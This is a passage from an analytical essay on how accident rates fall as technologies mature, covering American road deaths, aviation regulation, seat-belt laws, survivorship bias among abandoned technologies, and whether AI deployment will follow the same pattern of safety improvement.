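The total therefore grows as N^(1−b). With b = 0.5, ten times the exposure means 10^0.5, or about 3.2 times the accidents, even though the accident rate has fallen by 68%. With the exponent of 0.18 estimated earlier for reactors, the same increase in exposure means 6.6 times the accidents. The total approaches a ceiling only if b is above 1.

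The choice between these two formulas matters most when use grows quickly. If cumulative use grows tenfold in a year, a power law with b = 0.5 predicts that the rate will fall by 68%, while an exponential decline with a ten-year halving time predicts a fall of 7%.

The third formula comes from the nuclear engineer Romney Duffey and the aviation-safety specialist John Saull. They assume that people learn from mistakes, so the rate improves fastest when there are many mistakes to learn from. The rate falls exponentially with experience towards a floor, r_min:

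r(N) = r_min + (r₀ − r_min)·e^(−cN)

The constant c sets the speed of learning. After enough experience, further use hardly lowers the accident rate, so the number of accidents grows in proportion to use.

### Testing the formulas on American roads

American roads are a good test because driving grew much faster before 1966 than after. If total driving experience made the roads safer, the death rate should have fallen more slowly after 1966.

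| | 1921–66 | 1966–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the death rate per year | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Growth in cumulative VMT | 330-fold | 8.6-fold |
| Doublings of cumulative VMT | 8.4 | 3.1 |
| Exponent b | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Fall in the death rate per doubling | 16% | 40% |

These exponents use only the first and last year of each period and count miles from 1921. Including the Federal Highway Administration's doubtful mileage for 1900–20 raises the first exponent to about 0.35 and leaves the second at 0.75. Either way, the exponent at least doubles from the first period to the second, so no single power law fits the whole record.

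A forecaster in 1966 would have done better with the exponential decline than with the power law. Extending the exponential to 2025 gives about 0.8 deaths per 100 million VMT, somewhat below the actual rate of 1.10. The power law with b = 0.25 gives 3.2, nearly three times the actual rate. The old pace of decline also seems to have returned recently. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026) reports that deaths fell by 2.5% in the first half of 2026 while driving rose by 0.8%, which means the rate fell by about 3%, close to the average since 1921.

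This is evidence against total miles driven as the main cause of safer roads. Engineers learn little from another billion miles on the same roads in the same cars. They need time to design a better car or road, and owners need time to replace the old ones. In *Laws of accident causation*, however, Elvik proposes a "universal law of learning", by which people get uniformly better at detecting and controlling traffic hazards as the amount of travel increases. This could still hold for a new driver's first years even if the nation's cumulative mileage predicts little.

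The exponential decline looks less steady over other years. Brüde and Elvik (2015), in *The turning point in the number of traffic fatalities*, split the American record at 1972, when deaths peaked, and found that the death rate fell by 1.9% a year in 1948–72 and by 3.3% a year in 1973–2012. The power law's exponent still doubles between the two periods, from about 0.42 to 0.87, so neither formula fits exactly.

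Brüde and Elvik compared six countries:

| Country | Yearly fall before the peak in deaths | Yearly fall after it |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Great Britain | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| Netherlands | 4.6% | 6.1% |
| Norway | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| Sweden | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| United States | 1.9% | 3.3% |

Improvement sped up in four countries and slowed in Sweden, while the change in Denmark could be due to chance.

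Brüde and Elvik were answering the Dutch researcher Siem Oppe, who had argued that the peak in traffic deaths needed no special explanation. In Oppe's model, the death rate falls by a constant percentage while traffic growth gradually slows, so deaths must eventually decline. The model fitted the data well, but Oppe had fitted it to years on both sides of the peak, and almost any reasonable curve fitted that way would show a peak. Brüde and Elvik fitted their models only to the years before the peak and extended them. The models predicted that deaths in Norway would peak at 611 in 1985, but they actually peaked at 560 in 1970. For Great Britain and the United States, the models predicted no peak. This is the right way to test any safety learning curve, because a curve can fit past data closely and still predict poorly.

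### When everything rises together

Driving did not grow at a steady rate, so road data could be used to distinguish a power law in cumulative exposure from an exponential decline in time. Often the two formulas can't be distinguished. If cumulative exposure N grows at a steady rate g, then N is proportional to e^(gt), and N^(−b) is proportional to e^(−bgt). The power law is then the same curve as an exponential decline with k = bg, and no amount of accident data from that period can show which formula is right.

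Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, studied this problem using the costs of 51 products and technologies. Cumulative production mostly grew smoothly and exponentially, so forecasts based on experience performed about as well as those based on time. They also cite a study of technologies whose costs fell exponentially with time even though experience did not grow exponentially. Deaths per mile on American roads also fell exponentially with time.

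Two quantities with steady trends will correlate closely even if they are unrelated, which statisticians call spurious regression. For example, the American road death rate would fit the cumulative number of Hollywood films about as well as it fits cumulative miles driven. Lafond and colleagues found a standard warning sign of spurious regression in about half of their cases when they compared levels of cost and experience. They compared yearly changes instead, but acknowledge that this does not solve the problem well when experience grows so smoothly.

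Causation can also run the other way. Lower prices lead people to buy more, and safer flights probably lead people to fly more. Exposure and safety would then rise together even if nobody learned anything from the extra flights.

Part of a recorded decline in accident rates may not be real. *Risk of road traffic injury in Norway 1970–2022* reports that the risk of death and injury fell by more than 70% for most groups of road users. Two of the five explanations it lists, less complete reporting of injuries and errors in the estimates of exposure, would not be real improvements in safety.

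Even when the formula is right, a short record gives a poor forecast. For a series with a steady trend and random yearly changes, Lafond and colleagues give the expected squared error of a forecast as

K²·(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of the random yearly change, m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks. With m = 5 and τ = 20, the typical error is 10K. If the rate typically strays from its trend by 5% a year, a 20-year forecast could easily be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.6. Five years is about as long as the driverless record of any robotaxi company.

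### Duffey and Saull's universal curve

Duffey and Saull go further than proposing a formula. They claim that one curve, with the same constant, describes learning in all technologies. Duffey (2008), in *New Laws of Practice for Learning and Error Correction*, gives it as

E* = e^(−3N*)

N* is experience as a share of the greatest experience in the series, so it runs from 0 to 1. E* is the share of the possible improvement still to come, (r − r_min)/(r₀ − r_min). When N* is 0.5, 22% of the improvement should still be to come. Duffey reports that the constant 3 comes from a fit to about 800 data points covering some 200 years and many technologies.

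The idea of a floor has some support. The risk of a new rocket, for example, levels off after its early flights. The claim of a universal curve is much weaker, mainly because each series is rescaled by its own first rate, lowest rate and greatest experience. Every successful technology therefore starts at 1 and ends near 0, and any curve that falls quickly and then slowly will look roughly like the universal one.

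Duffey tested the universal curve on five tasks, including tossing balls at a target and typesetting, for which psychologists had found that successes follow a power law of practice. He had no figures for failures, so he derived them from the formulas for successes. He concluded that the results "align almost exactly" with the curve. But at the halfway point the five formulas give values of E* from 0.18 to 0.40, compared with 0.22 on the curve. Because the points come from power laws, even a close match couldn't be evidence that learning is exponential.

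The curve fits American road deaths poorly. With a floor of 1.08 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles traveled and total mileage up to 2025 as the maximum experience, it gives a rate of about 17 for 1966, three times the actual 5.50. No single constant fits all three years tested, since it would have to be 35 to match the rate in 1940, 14 to match 1966 and 9 to match 1990.

The curve is of little use for forecasting either, since nobody knows the lowest rate or the greatest experience until the improvement is over. Duffey and Saull have suggested a general floor of about one failure per 100,000 to 200,000 hours. Airlines had about one fatal accident per 9.5 million flights in 2025 by ICAO's count, which is far below that floor. The floor for minor injuries would be much higher than the one for fatal crashes, so a single number for all failures makes little sense.

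The exponential shape of a curve also doesn't show how people learn. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), researchers independently derived the same exponential curve in a dozen twentieth-century models, from starting points as different as chemical reactions and radioactive decay. In one of the paper's own models, the floor is the point where learners forget old lessons as fast as they master new ones. If that is true of safety, the floor can move, and an organisation's accident rate could rise again after it loses experienced staff.

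### Technologies that people gave up

All the technologies in the comparison table lasted, apart from the western steamboats, which lost their traffic to railways. This invites survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that stayed in use. Some technologies ended because of the harm they did:

| Technology | Main period of use | Harm | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen passenger airships | 1910–37 | 48 deaths on the British R101 in 1930 and 36 in the *Hindenburg* fire in 1937 | Accidents, and competition from aeroplanes |
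| Thalidomide as a sedative | 1957–62 | More than 10,000 babies born with malformations | Harm in normal use |
| Shoe-fitting X-ray machines | 1920s–60s | Radiation doses to customers and shop staff, with an unknown number of injuries | Harm in normal use |
| Leaded petrol for cars | 1923–2021 | Damage to children's brains and adults' hearts | Harm in normal use |
| Nuclear power in Italy and Germany | 1960s–1990 in Italy, 1960s–2023 in Germany | Disasters abroad, at Chernobyl and Fukushima | Fear of accidents |

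Only the airships and the nuclear phase-outs belong in a comparison of accidents. Shoe-fitting machines and thalidomide caused harm in normal use. The machines exposed customers to radiation even when they worked properly, and thalidomide harmed unborn children at the prescribed dose. A wider judgement about new technology should still count such harms, because they include some of the worst cases.

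Leaded petrol caused harm both through accidents and through normal use. In 1924, lead poisoning at a New Jersey plant killed five workers, and the manufacturer suspended sales the next year. It resumed them in 1926 after a government committee found no good reason for a ban. Exhaust fumes later caused far greater harm, which no accident count would include. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021.

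World totals for nuclear accidents and reactor-years still include the reactors that Germany closed, so national phase-outs do little to bias a rate calculated from those totals. A researcher would introduce bias by counting only countries that still run reactors.

Dangerous designs also disappear from technologies that survive. The supersonic Concorde had one fatal crash in about 90,000 flights, or 11 per million, roughly ten times the rate of hull losses for all jets since 1959. Its airlines retired it in 2003, three years after the crash, though cost and falling demand also played a part. One crash is too few to show that Concorde was more dangerous than other jets. When airlines replace a bad design with a better one, passengers become safer, so this kind of selection is part of the improvement, not a bias.

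### How large the bias could be

Suppose ten new technologies all start with 100 accidents per million uses. The public gives up any technology whose rate is still above 50 after 20 years.

| Number of technologies | Halving time | Rate after 20 years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 years | 25 | Stay in use |
| 3 | 40 years | 71 | Abandoned |
| 3 | Never improve | 100 | Abandoned |

A historian who studies only the four surviving technologies finds that rates fall by 75% in 20 years, halving every ten years. The average rate across all ten technologies fell only from 100 to 61 in the same period, which is a halving time of about 28 years. The historian would therefore expect the next new technology to improve nearly three times as fast as the ten did on average.

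Luck can create the same bias even if all technologies are equally safe. Suppose each of ten technologies has a 30% chance of a disaster in its first decade, and people abandon those that have one. About seven will survive, all without an early disaster, so someone who looks only at the survivors would estimate the risk at zero rather than 30%.

The size of the bias is unknown, because nobody has a complete list of abandoned technologies with their accident rates. The table also leaves out technologies that were safe from the start, because historians write more about accidents with technologies like boilers than about the accident record of the telephone. This omission has the opposite effect, so the table probably exaggerates how dangerous a typical new technology is. The surviving technologies' rates of improvement are more likely to be misleading than their starting accident rates.

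### Do people avoid unsafe technologies?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has argued that unsafe technologies rarely make the world much worse, because people use them less. People will fly only if they think it is worth the danger, so those who fly are on average better off despite the crashes. Accidents can do great damage overall only if they mostly hurt people other than the users, as when a virus escapes from a laboratory. Unless an early disaster removes the chance to fix the technology, Garfinkel expects even this kind of harm to shrink over time, since everyone has some reason to make the technology safer. He worries more about technologies that do harm when they work as intended.

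The abandoned technologies mostly fit his distinction. Airship passengers bore the risk themselves and could switch to ships or aeroplanes, and the business collapsed soon after the *Hindenburg* fire. Drivers who bought leaded petrol harmed everyone nearby, and the fuel stayed on sale for nearly a century.

His argument also depends on users knowing the risk. Parents who put their children's feet in an X-ray machine did not know it, and early steamboat passengers had no reliable figures. On the western rivers, travel per year roughly quadrupled between 1825–29 and 1831–38, although the risk per mile of dying in a boiler explosion rose by about a quarter. This shows that a high accident rate need not hold back use when the alternatives are slow or expensive, but it doesn't refute Garfinkel, because the journey may well have been worth the danger.

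The main reply to Garfinkel is that people or countries competing with a rival may accept a danger they would otherwise avoid. During the Cold War, the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all, and American officials knowingly accepted a higher risk of accidents in return. Several of the bombers crashed, including one in Greenland in 1968, which did not cause a nuclear explosion. Denmark, which governed Greenland, had a policy against nuclear weapons on its territory, yet Danes carried part of the risk and had little power to reduce it.

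Garfinkel accepts that this can happen but thinks it takes an unusual combination. The technology must be very valuable to its users and fairly safe for them, very dangerous to others, and slow to become safer. Nuclear weapons meet these conditions because a country may think its survival depends on them. He finds it easiest to imagine AI accidents doing permanent damage if AI systems resemble nuclear weapons, and harder if many people use ordinary systems that change the world gradually.

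The competition reply seems right about incentives, but the bomber example also partly supports Garfinkel. The United States eventually stopped the flights and relied instead on missiles and submarines, which were safer to keep ready. It had time to switch because none of the crashes caused a nuclear explosion.

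## How much of the gain came from regulation, and how long regulation took

Accident rates had often been falling for years before a government passed a safety law, so a lower rate afterwards is weak evidence that the law worked. Steamboat explosions per mile, for example, were already halving about every nine years before Congress passed an effective law in 1852. Governments also tend to act after unusually bad years, and the following years would probably be better even without a law. And companies often adopt a safety device before a law requires it.

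Researchers therefore have to estimate what the rate would have been without the law. The American car safety law of 1966 shows how much depends on that estimate. The actual death rate in 1972 was 4.33 per 100 million vehicle miles traveled. Simple projections from the road death series give three different verdicts:

| Assumed path without the law | Projected rate in 1972 | Actual rate compared with the projection |
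|---|---|---|
| Falls from its 1961 level at the 1921–61 pace | 3.18 | 36% higher |
| Falls from its 1966 level at the 1921–61 pace | 4.33 | The same |
| Falls from its 1966 level at the 1921–66 pace | 4.52 | 4% lower |

The law looks harmful in the first row, useless in the second and slightly helpful in the third. The first row is probably unfair to the law, because the death rate rose between 1961 and 1966, before any federal standard applied.

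### Peltzman and the 1966 act

The act let the federal government set safety standards for new cars. The government soon required features including seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a padded instrument panel and a dual braking system, according to Econlib. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without these features.

The economist Sam Peltzman tested this in 1975. He related the death rate before regulation to incomes, the cost of accidents and other factors, and used that relationship to predict the rate after 1966. The actual rate was no lower than predicted. His most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". His figures over time suggested that fewer people died inside cars, but that more pedestrians died and nonfatal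 accidents increased.

Peltzman's explanation was that people drive less carefully in safer cars. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation* turns this into a small model. A driver chooses an accident risk x and a driving intensity y, which covers speed, overtaking and so on. A safer car, with a higher S, allows more intensity for the same risk:

y = S·x

The driver likes intensity and dislikes risk, and maximises

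U = (1 − x)^c · y^d

where c and d measure how much the driver cares about each. Putting S·x in place of y and maximising gives x = d/(c + d). S has dropped out, so the driver accepts the same risk in any car. If c and d are equal, that risk is 50%, a deliberately unrealistic number. An engineer would expect a car twice as safe to cut it to 25%, but this driver doubles the intensity and stays at 50%.

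The complete offset comes from the formula chosen for U. Other preferences give a partial offset or none, so only data can show how large the offset is. Peltzman was more cautious in a longer study the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman 1975). Its abstract describes the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

Critics attacked Peltzman's statistics. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, argued that Peltzman had used unsuitable totals and poor stand-ins for what he wanted to measure. Peltzman's count of deaths outside cars included motorcyclists, for example, whose numbers can rise for reasons unrelated to car design. Robertson accounted for motorcycles, removed the doubtful measures, and found with the same kind of model that regulation had reduced deaths. The statistician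 H. C. Joksch rebuilt Peltzman's regressions and found them too unstable for prediction, in a published exchange with Peltzman titled *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976).

Later economists found benefits too. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the engineering gains "appear to swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found that regulation saved lives, with little or no offset. In a 2016 interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), Peltzman called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He still defends the theory and notes that critics mostly dispute the size of the effect.

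The benefit was also hard to see when Peltzman looked for it. The standards applied only to new cars, so it took years for most cars on the road to have the devices. Drivers also had to fasten the belts, and even in 1985 only 19% did.

### Seat-belt laws as a better test

American states made seat belt use mandatory at different times, starting with New York in December 1984. Researchers can therefore compare states that had just passed a law with states that had not, which separates the effect of the laws from that of nationwide changes such as better cars. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) makes this comparison for 1983–97.

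People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison can make seat belts look harmful. Cohen and Einav avoided this problem by using only the changes in belt use that seat belt laws produced. Laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points, while weaker laws that let police fine only drivers stopped for something else raised it by about 11.

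"The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities" (Cohen and Einav, 2003) estimates that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year. The government's estimate was 5,536. The paper found no significant increase in deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, more of whom would be expected to die if wearing belts made drivers careless.

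*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. The stronger laws reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5% to 9%. The weaker laws had a smaller effect, which depended on the statistical method. Before the stronger laws, death rates in the states that passed them followed the same trend as elsewhere, so an earlier decline can't explain the result. There was little sign of riskier driving, but in most of the tests that gave larger states more weight, upgrading a weak law to a strong one was associated with more deaths among people outside vehicles.

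In the newest reassessment, *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) are more sceptical about how much seat belts help. They note that studies based on crashes find that belts cut deaths by 40% to 60%, while studies of whole states find about 10%. They attribute the gap to bias in the crash studies, which omit everyone who avoided a crash and ignore changes in how people drive.

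Part of that gap arises because the crash studies estimate the benefit to a person who wears a belt, while the state studies mostly estimate the effect of a law that gets some people to start wearing one. Suppose a belt cuts the wearer's risk of death by 45% and a law raises use from 30% to 52%. Deaths should then fall by about 11%. The 5% to 9% that Anderson and colleagues found is somewhat lower, which could be because people drove less safely or because the most dangerous drivers ignored the law.

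Maheshri and Winston also point out that traffic deaths fell by only about 2% between 2000 and 2023, while seat belt use rose from 70% to 92%. But people drove more in 2023 than in 2000, and the death rate per mile fell by about 18%.

Their warning about drivers' behaviour is still reasonable for other devices. They cite an earlier study by Winston, Maheshri and Fred Mannering in which riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes.

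### What the car evidence supports

Laws that get people to wear seat belts save lives, and any resulting increase in careless driving cancels only a small part of the gain. The standards under the 1966 act probably saved lives too, since they put the belts in the cars. It is much harder to say how much of the long decline in the death rate came from regulation.

ISHN reports that Robertson later credited federal and state policies with saving 5.8 million lives between 1968 and 2015, almost ten times an earlier government estimate for a similar period. An expert at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety called Robertson's figure far too high.

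The expert seems to be right. If the death rate had stayed at its 1966 level until 2015, about 3.6 million more people would have died over the same miles. Robertson's figure is possible only if roads would have become much deadlier than in 1966 without the policies, although the rate had been falling for decades. The government estimate of roughly 600,000 lives seems more plausible. It is about a sixth of the 3.6 million, and better roads, better medicine and improvements that carmakers would have made anyway could account for the rest.

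### Three aviation laws

The United States regulated flying at a much earlier stage than it regulated driving. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. Aviation companies supported the act because they hoped federal rules would persuade the public to fly.

Crashes led to the next two laws. In 1931 an airliner crash in Kansas killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach, and the public demanded stronger oversight. A crash in Missouri in 1935 killed Senator Bronson Cutting, and Congress investigated the government's role in aviation safety. According to Quartz, these accidents led to the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, which created an independent safety authority. On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. They were flying outside the area where controllers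 kept planes apart. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 put one agency, now the FAA, in charge of safety rules and air traffic control.

Before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence that the two later acts improved safety, even though the improvements look large. The death rate fell sharply in 1939, but there were too few crashes to credit the 1938 act with much of the drop. The 1958 act came just as airlines were introducing jets. *Aviation Safety* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, attributes the long fall in accidents to technology, including more reliable jet engines, better instruments, wider radar coverage and devices that warn of an impending crash.

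Regulation still mattered. The government ran the radar and required all airlines to install the warning devices engineers had invented, including airlines that would not have paid for them voluntarily.

### What the Commercial Aviation Safety Team achieved

Between July 1994 and January 1997, 13 major fatal accidents on US airlines killed 841 people. In February 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years. That year the government, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which worked by voluntary agreement.

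A 2007 article in AeroSafety World by Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, describes the team's method. The team started with the three types of accident that killed the most people: flying a working plane into the ground, losing control in flight, and accidents on approach and landing. For each type, one group of experts studied accidents step by step, listed possible remedies and scored how well each would have worked. A second group then assessed whether the best remedies were affordable and practical. The experts produced 292 ideas for loss of control alone, which the team reduced to a few broad projects in aircraft design, procedures and training.

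By October 2007 the team had finished 40 of its 65 projects. It estimated that its work had reduced the risk of fatal accidents by 73%, just short of the goal. Analysts calculated this figure by weighting past accidents by severity and estimating how much of that risk each project would have removed. They did not measure how many accidents the projects had prevented.

The better-known figure is an 83% fall in the risk of death between 1998 and 2008. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) credits this fall to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". The percentage can't come from comparing only those two years, because the Bureau of Transportation Statistics lists one death on US airlines in 1998 and three in 2008. The starting point is presumably an average over earlier years.

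The choice of starting point matters a great deal here:

| Years | Average deaths a year on US airlines |
|---|---|
| 1990–93 | 31 |
| 1994–96 | 262 |
| 1997–99 | 7 |
| 2002–09 | 21 |

The average for 2002–09 is 92% below that for 1994–96, the GAO's baseline for the 80% goal, but only a third below that for 1990–93. Including 2000 and 2001, but not the September 11 attacks, would raise the average to about 50, mainly because of a crash in New York in November 2001. The number of flights grew over these years, so the risk per flight fell more than the number of deaths did.

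The steepest drop also came too early for CAST to deserve much credit. The team received its first full analysis in November 1998, and by April 2000 it had started to apply remedies for only two of the six problems it was studying in commercial aviation. The toll would probably have fallen after three very bad years even without the team.

As a rough comparison, the worldwide risk per boarding about halved between 1988–97 and 1998–2007, according to figures in MIT News. If the American fall was 83%, the United States improved much faster than the world average. CAST may explain part of the difference, but the bad luck in its baseline may also explain part of it.

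The evidence is better for some individual measures. Pilots had begun to ignore terrain warnings because some were false alarms. Airlines pooled their flight data to find the cause, CAST recommended two changes, and reports of false alarms fell. The GAO had recommended using indicators like these reports because fatal accidents are too rare to show whether one remedy works.

CAST probably made flying safer, mostly by directing money to the remedies that would prevent the most deaths, but nobody can say by how much. Its members had financial reasons to cooperate. The team estimated that accidents cost an average of $90 per flight and that its plan would reduce this to $32, saving more than $670 million a year. The plan was to cost $540 million over 13 years.

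### Insurers, lawsuits and reputation

Insurers can demand safety measures without waiting for a law. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured, which gave owners on land a reason to maintain them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes two later examples. In 1894 insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, to deal with the new dangers of electricity. Another project pooled American malpractice claims and turned them into advice for doctors. Trout and colleagues credit it with helping to cause a sharp fall in deaths, but many of them work in insurance, and medicine was also improving in other ways at the time.

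Lawsuits have a mixed record. The threat of damages gives a company a reason to prevent accidents, but only if victims can sue and the company can pay. Few steamboat victims sued, and contracts protect many software companies from lawsuits. A 1908 federal law made it easier for injured American railway workers to win damages. The law probably made dangerous work more expensive for the railways, but new equipment was spreading at the same time, so the law's effect is hard to isolate.

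Reputation can matter more than either when customers have a choice. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's revenue and pre-tax profit took a $5.6 billion hit in one quarter, according to Quartz, though regulators had grounded the plane, so market pressure wasn't the only cause. Reputation also does little to protect people who aren't customers, such as pedestrians or the neighbours of a chemical plant.

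Better materials also helped. Steel, for example, was stronger and more uniform than the iron it replaced in boilers and rails. That change would have happened without any safety law, because steel also lasted longer.

### From the first deaths to the first effective law

The table compares the time from the first known deaths to the first national law that probably made a real difference with the time from a disaster to the law that followed it.

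| Case | First deaths | First effective law | Delay | Disaster that led to a law | Time from disaster to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US steamboats | 1816 | 1852 | 36 years | *Moselle*, 1838 | 3 months, to the weak 1838 act |
| British and Irish passenger trains | 1830 | 1889 | 59 years | Armagh, 1889 | Under 3 months |
| US railway workers | 1831 | 1893 | 62 years | None | |
| US car design | 1899 | 1966 | 67 years | None | |
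| US aircraft | 1908 | 1926 | 18 years | Missouri, 1935; Grand Canyon, 1956 | 3 years, to the 1938 act; 2 years, to the 1958 act |
| European chemical plants | 1921 or earlier | 1982 | Over 60 years | Seveso, 1976 | 6 years |
| US nuclear reactors | 1961 | 1954 | Law came 7 years earlier | None | |

Which laws count as effective is a matter of judgement, and a stricter or looser standard would move some of these dates by decades. Britain, for example, had railway inspectors from 1840, and American states licensed drivers long before Congress regulated car design.

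Even so, the first delay is usually far longer than the second. In the median case, an effective law took 59 years, but governments acted within months or a few years once a disaster had made the danger well known. They could act this fast partly because the remedy often existed already. For example, British railway companies were using automatic brakes and block signalling well before the Armagh rail disaster.

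The second delay is misleadingly short, because the table includes only disasters that led to a law. The 1830 explosion of the *Helen McGregor* led to money for research, but no regulation followed for eight years.

### Do only disasters produce safety rules?

The table shows that safety rules can be passed without a disaster. No single disaster preceded the 1893 railway act or the 1966 car safety act. The railway act dealt with the deaths of workers, who mostly died one at a time.

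Seat-belt laws are an even clearer counterexample. By 1995, 49 states had passed one, although nearly two thirds of Americans opposed such laws in a 1984 Gallup poll that Maheshri and Winston cite. The push came partly from the federal government, which said in 1984 that it would require airbags or automatic belts in new cars unless enough states made people wear belts. This gave carmakers a reason to lobby for the state laws.

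These cases all fit a weaker claim, that rules come only after many people have died. On American roads, for example, more than 40,000 people were dying each year. Nuclear power is the exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to run reactors only with a government licence, three years before the first large American nuclear power station opened. Officials already knew that radiation could kill, and the government had controlled the technology from the start, so it could set conditions before any company had a business to defend. The early rules did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, after which the government tightened them.

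## Where AI deployment differs from earlier technologies

Governments usually took decades to pass effective safety laws for earlier technologies, and AI is spreading in much less time. But AI companies can repair faults far faster than boiler makers or carmakers could. Whether AI follows the historical pattern depends largely on whether companies can repair faults quickly enough as use grows.

### Why AI might follow the pattern

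In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stress that a company can lose its business if its AI system fails in public. They see AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, like electricity, and think people can control it without technical breakthroughs. They argue that the more careful robotaxi companies did better, since Waymo leads the market while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit failed partly because of poor safety. They also list steamboats and early aviation among the industries that competed by cutting safety until regulation made companies bear the cost.

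Software repairs are easy to copy. Semafor reports that Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars in May 2025 after repeated collisions with gates and chains, and repaired them with a software update. AI companies can also log what their systems do, whereas a boiler explosion destroyed much of the evidence. These companies can test a model on thousands of tasks before anyone relies on it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to demand good results in minor jobs before they trust a system with important ones.

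Companies don't always pay for failures, though. American software has mostly escaped liability, as *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes, although AI may change that. US consumers filed about 800 lawsuits over AI in 2025, 140% more than in 2024, according to Trout and colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that market pressure was too weak in social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm. It may also be harder to prove that a chatbot's bad advice caused harm than to prove that a car crash did.

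Testing can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example is a sepsis prediction tool made by the medical software company Epic, which looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly copied diagnoses doctors had already made. Barkett and colleagues warn more generally that an organisation can complete every safety process and still cause a catastrophe.

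### An eight-month learning cycle

Trout and colleagues estimate that a cycle of development, deployment and learning from use takes about eight months for AI agents, ten years for cars, 45 years for aircraft and 50 years for nuclear power plants. They give no source or method for these figures, which they offer to illustrate what is possible, not to predict it.

If shorter cycles meant faster improvement, accident rates should have fallen fastest for cars. They didn't:

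| Technology | Learning cycle | Halving time of the accident rate | Cycles per halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (US deaths per mile) | 10 years | 23 years | 2.3 |
| Aircraft (deaths per boarding) | 45 years | 9 years | 0.2 |
| Reactors (all recorded accidents) | 50 years | 36 years | 0.7 |

Airline risk halved about five times within a single cycle, probably because airlines changed their training, procedures and equipment without waiting for new planes. If a cycle for AI agents lasts eight months and their accident rate took between 0.2 and 2.3 cycles to halve, it would halve in seven weeks to 18 months. That range is too wide to be much use, even if the eight-month figure is right.

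There is some direct evidence that AI incidents are becoming rarer relative to use. Trout and colleagues combined incident reports, lawsuits and companies' figures on misuse into an index of incidents, and user numbers, messages, computing volume and business spending into an index of use. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents nearly quadrupled while use grew 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%, halving about every ten months. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two of the data series. Use seems to have grown much faster than incidents, which weakens the argument in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) that the rise in Stanford's incident count is a sign that deployment is outpacing safety work.

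The 80% figure is uncertain because it comes from only three years of data, and the incident index mixes actual harm with misuse that companies stopped and claims that nobody has proved in court. Journalists may also have lost interest in ordinary failures. The only comparison within one company shows a smaller improvement. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. Better detection could be hiding some of the improvement.

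### When use grows faster than repairs

More than a billion people use AI, four years after ChatGPT appeared. AI use doubled in less than six months on Trout and colleagues' index, whereas American driving took about 11 years to double in the decades before 1972.

In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that people may have access to a system and hardly use it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. This is a good reason to count tasks instead of accounts. But business spending on AI models grew 25-fold between 2023 and 2025, so actual use grew too. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that new capabilities now reach users at once, while the slow spread of the internet gave people time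 to learn.

A simple example shows when fast growth outweighs learning. Suppose use doubles every D months, and the developer needs F months to find and fix the faults behind half of all accidents. Over a year, the number of accidents per month is multiplied by

2^(12/D − 12/F)

Accidents therefore rise whenever F is longer than D. If use doubles every six months, it quadruples in a year:

| Time to find and fix half the problem (F) | Accident rate after a year | Accidents per month after a year |
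|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6% of the original | 75% fewer |
| 6 months | 25% | No change |
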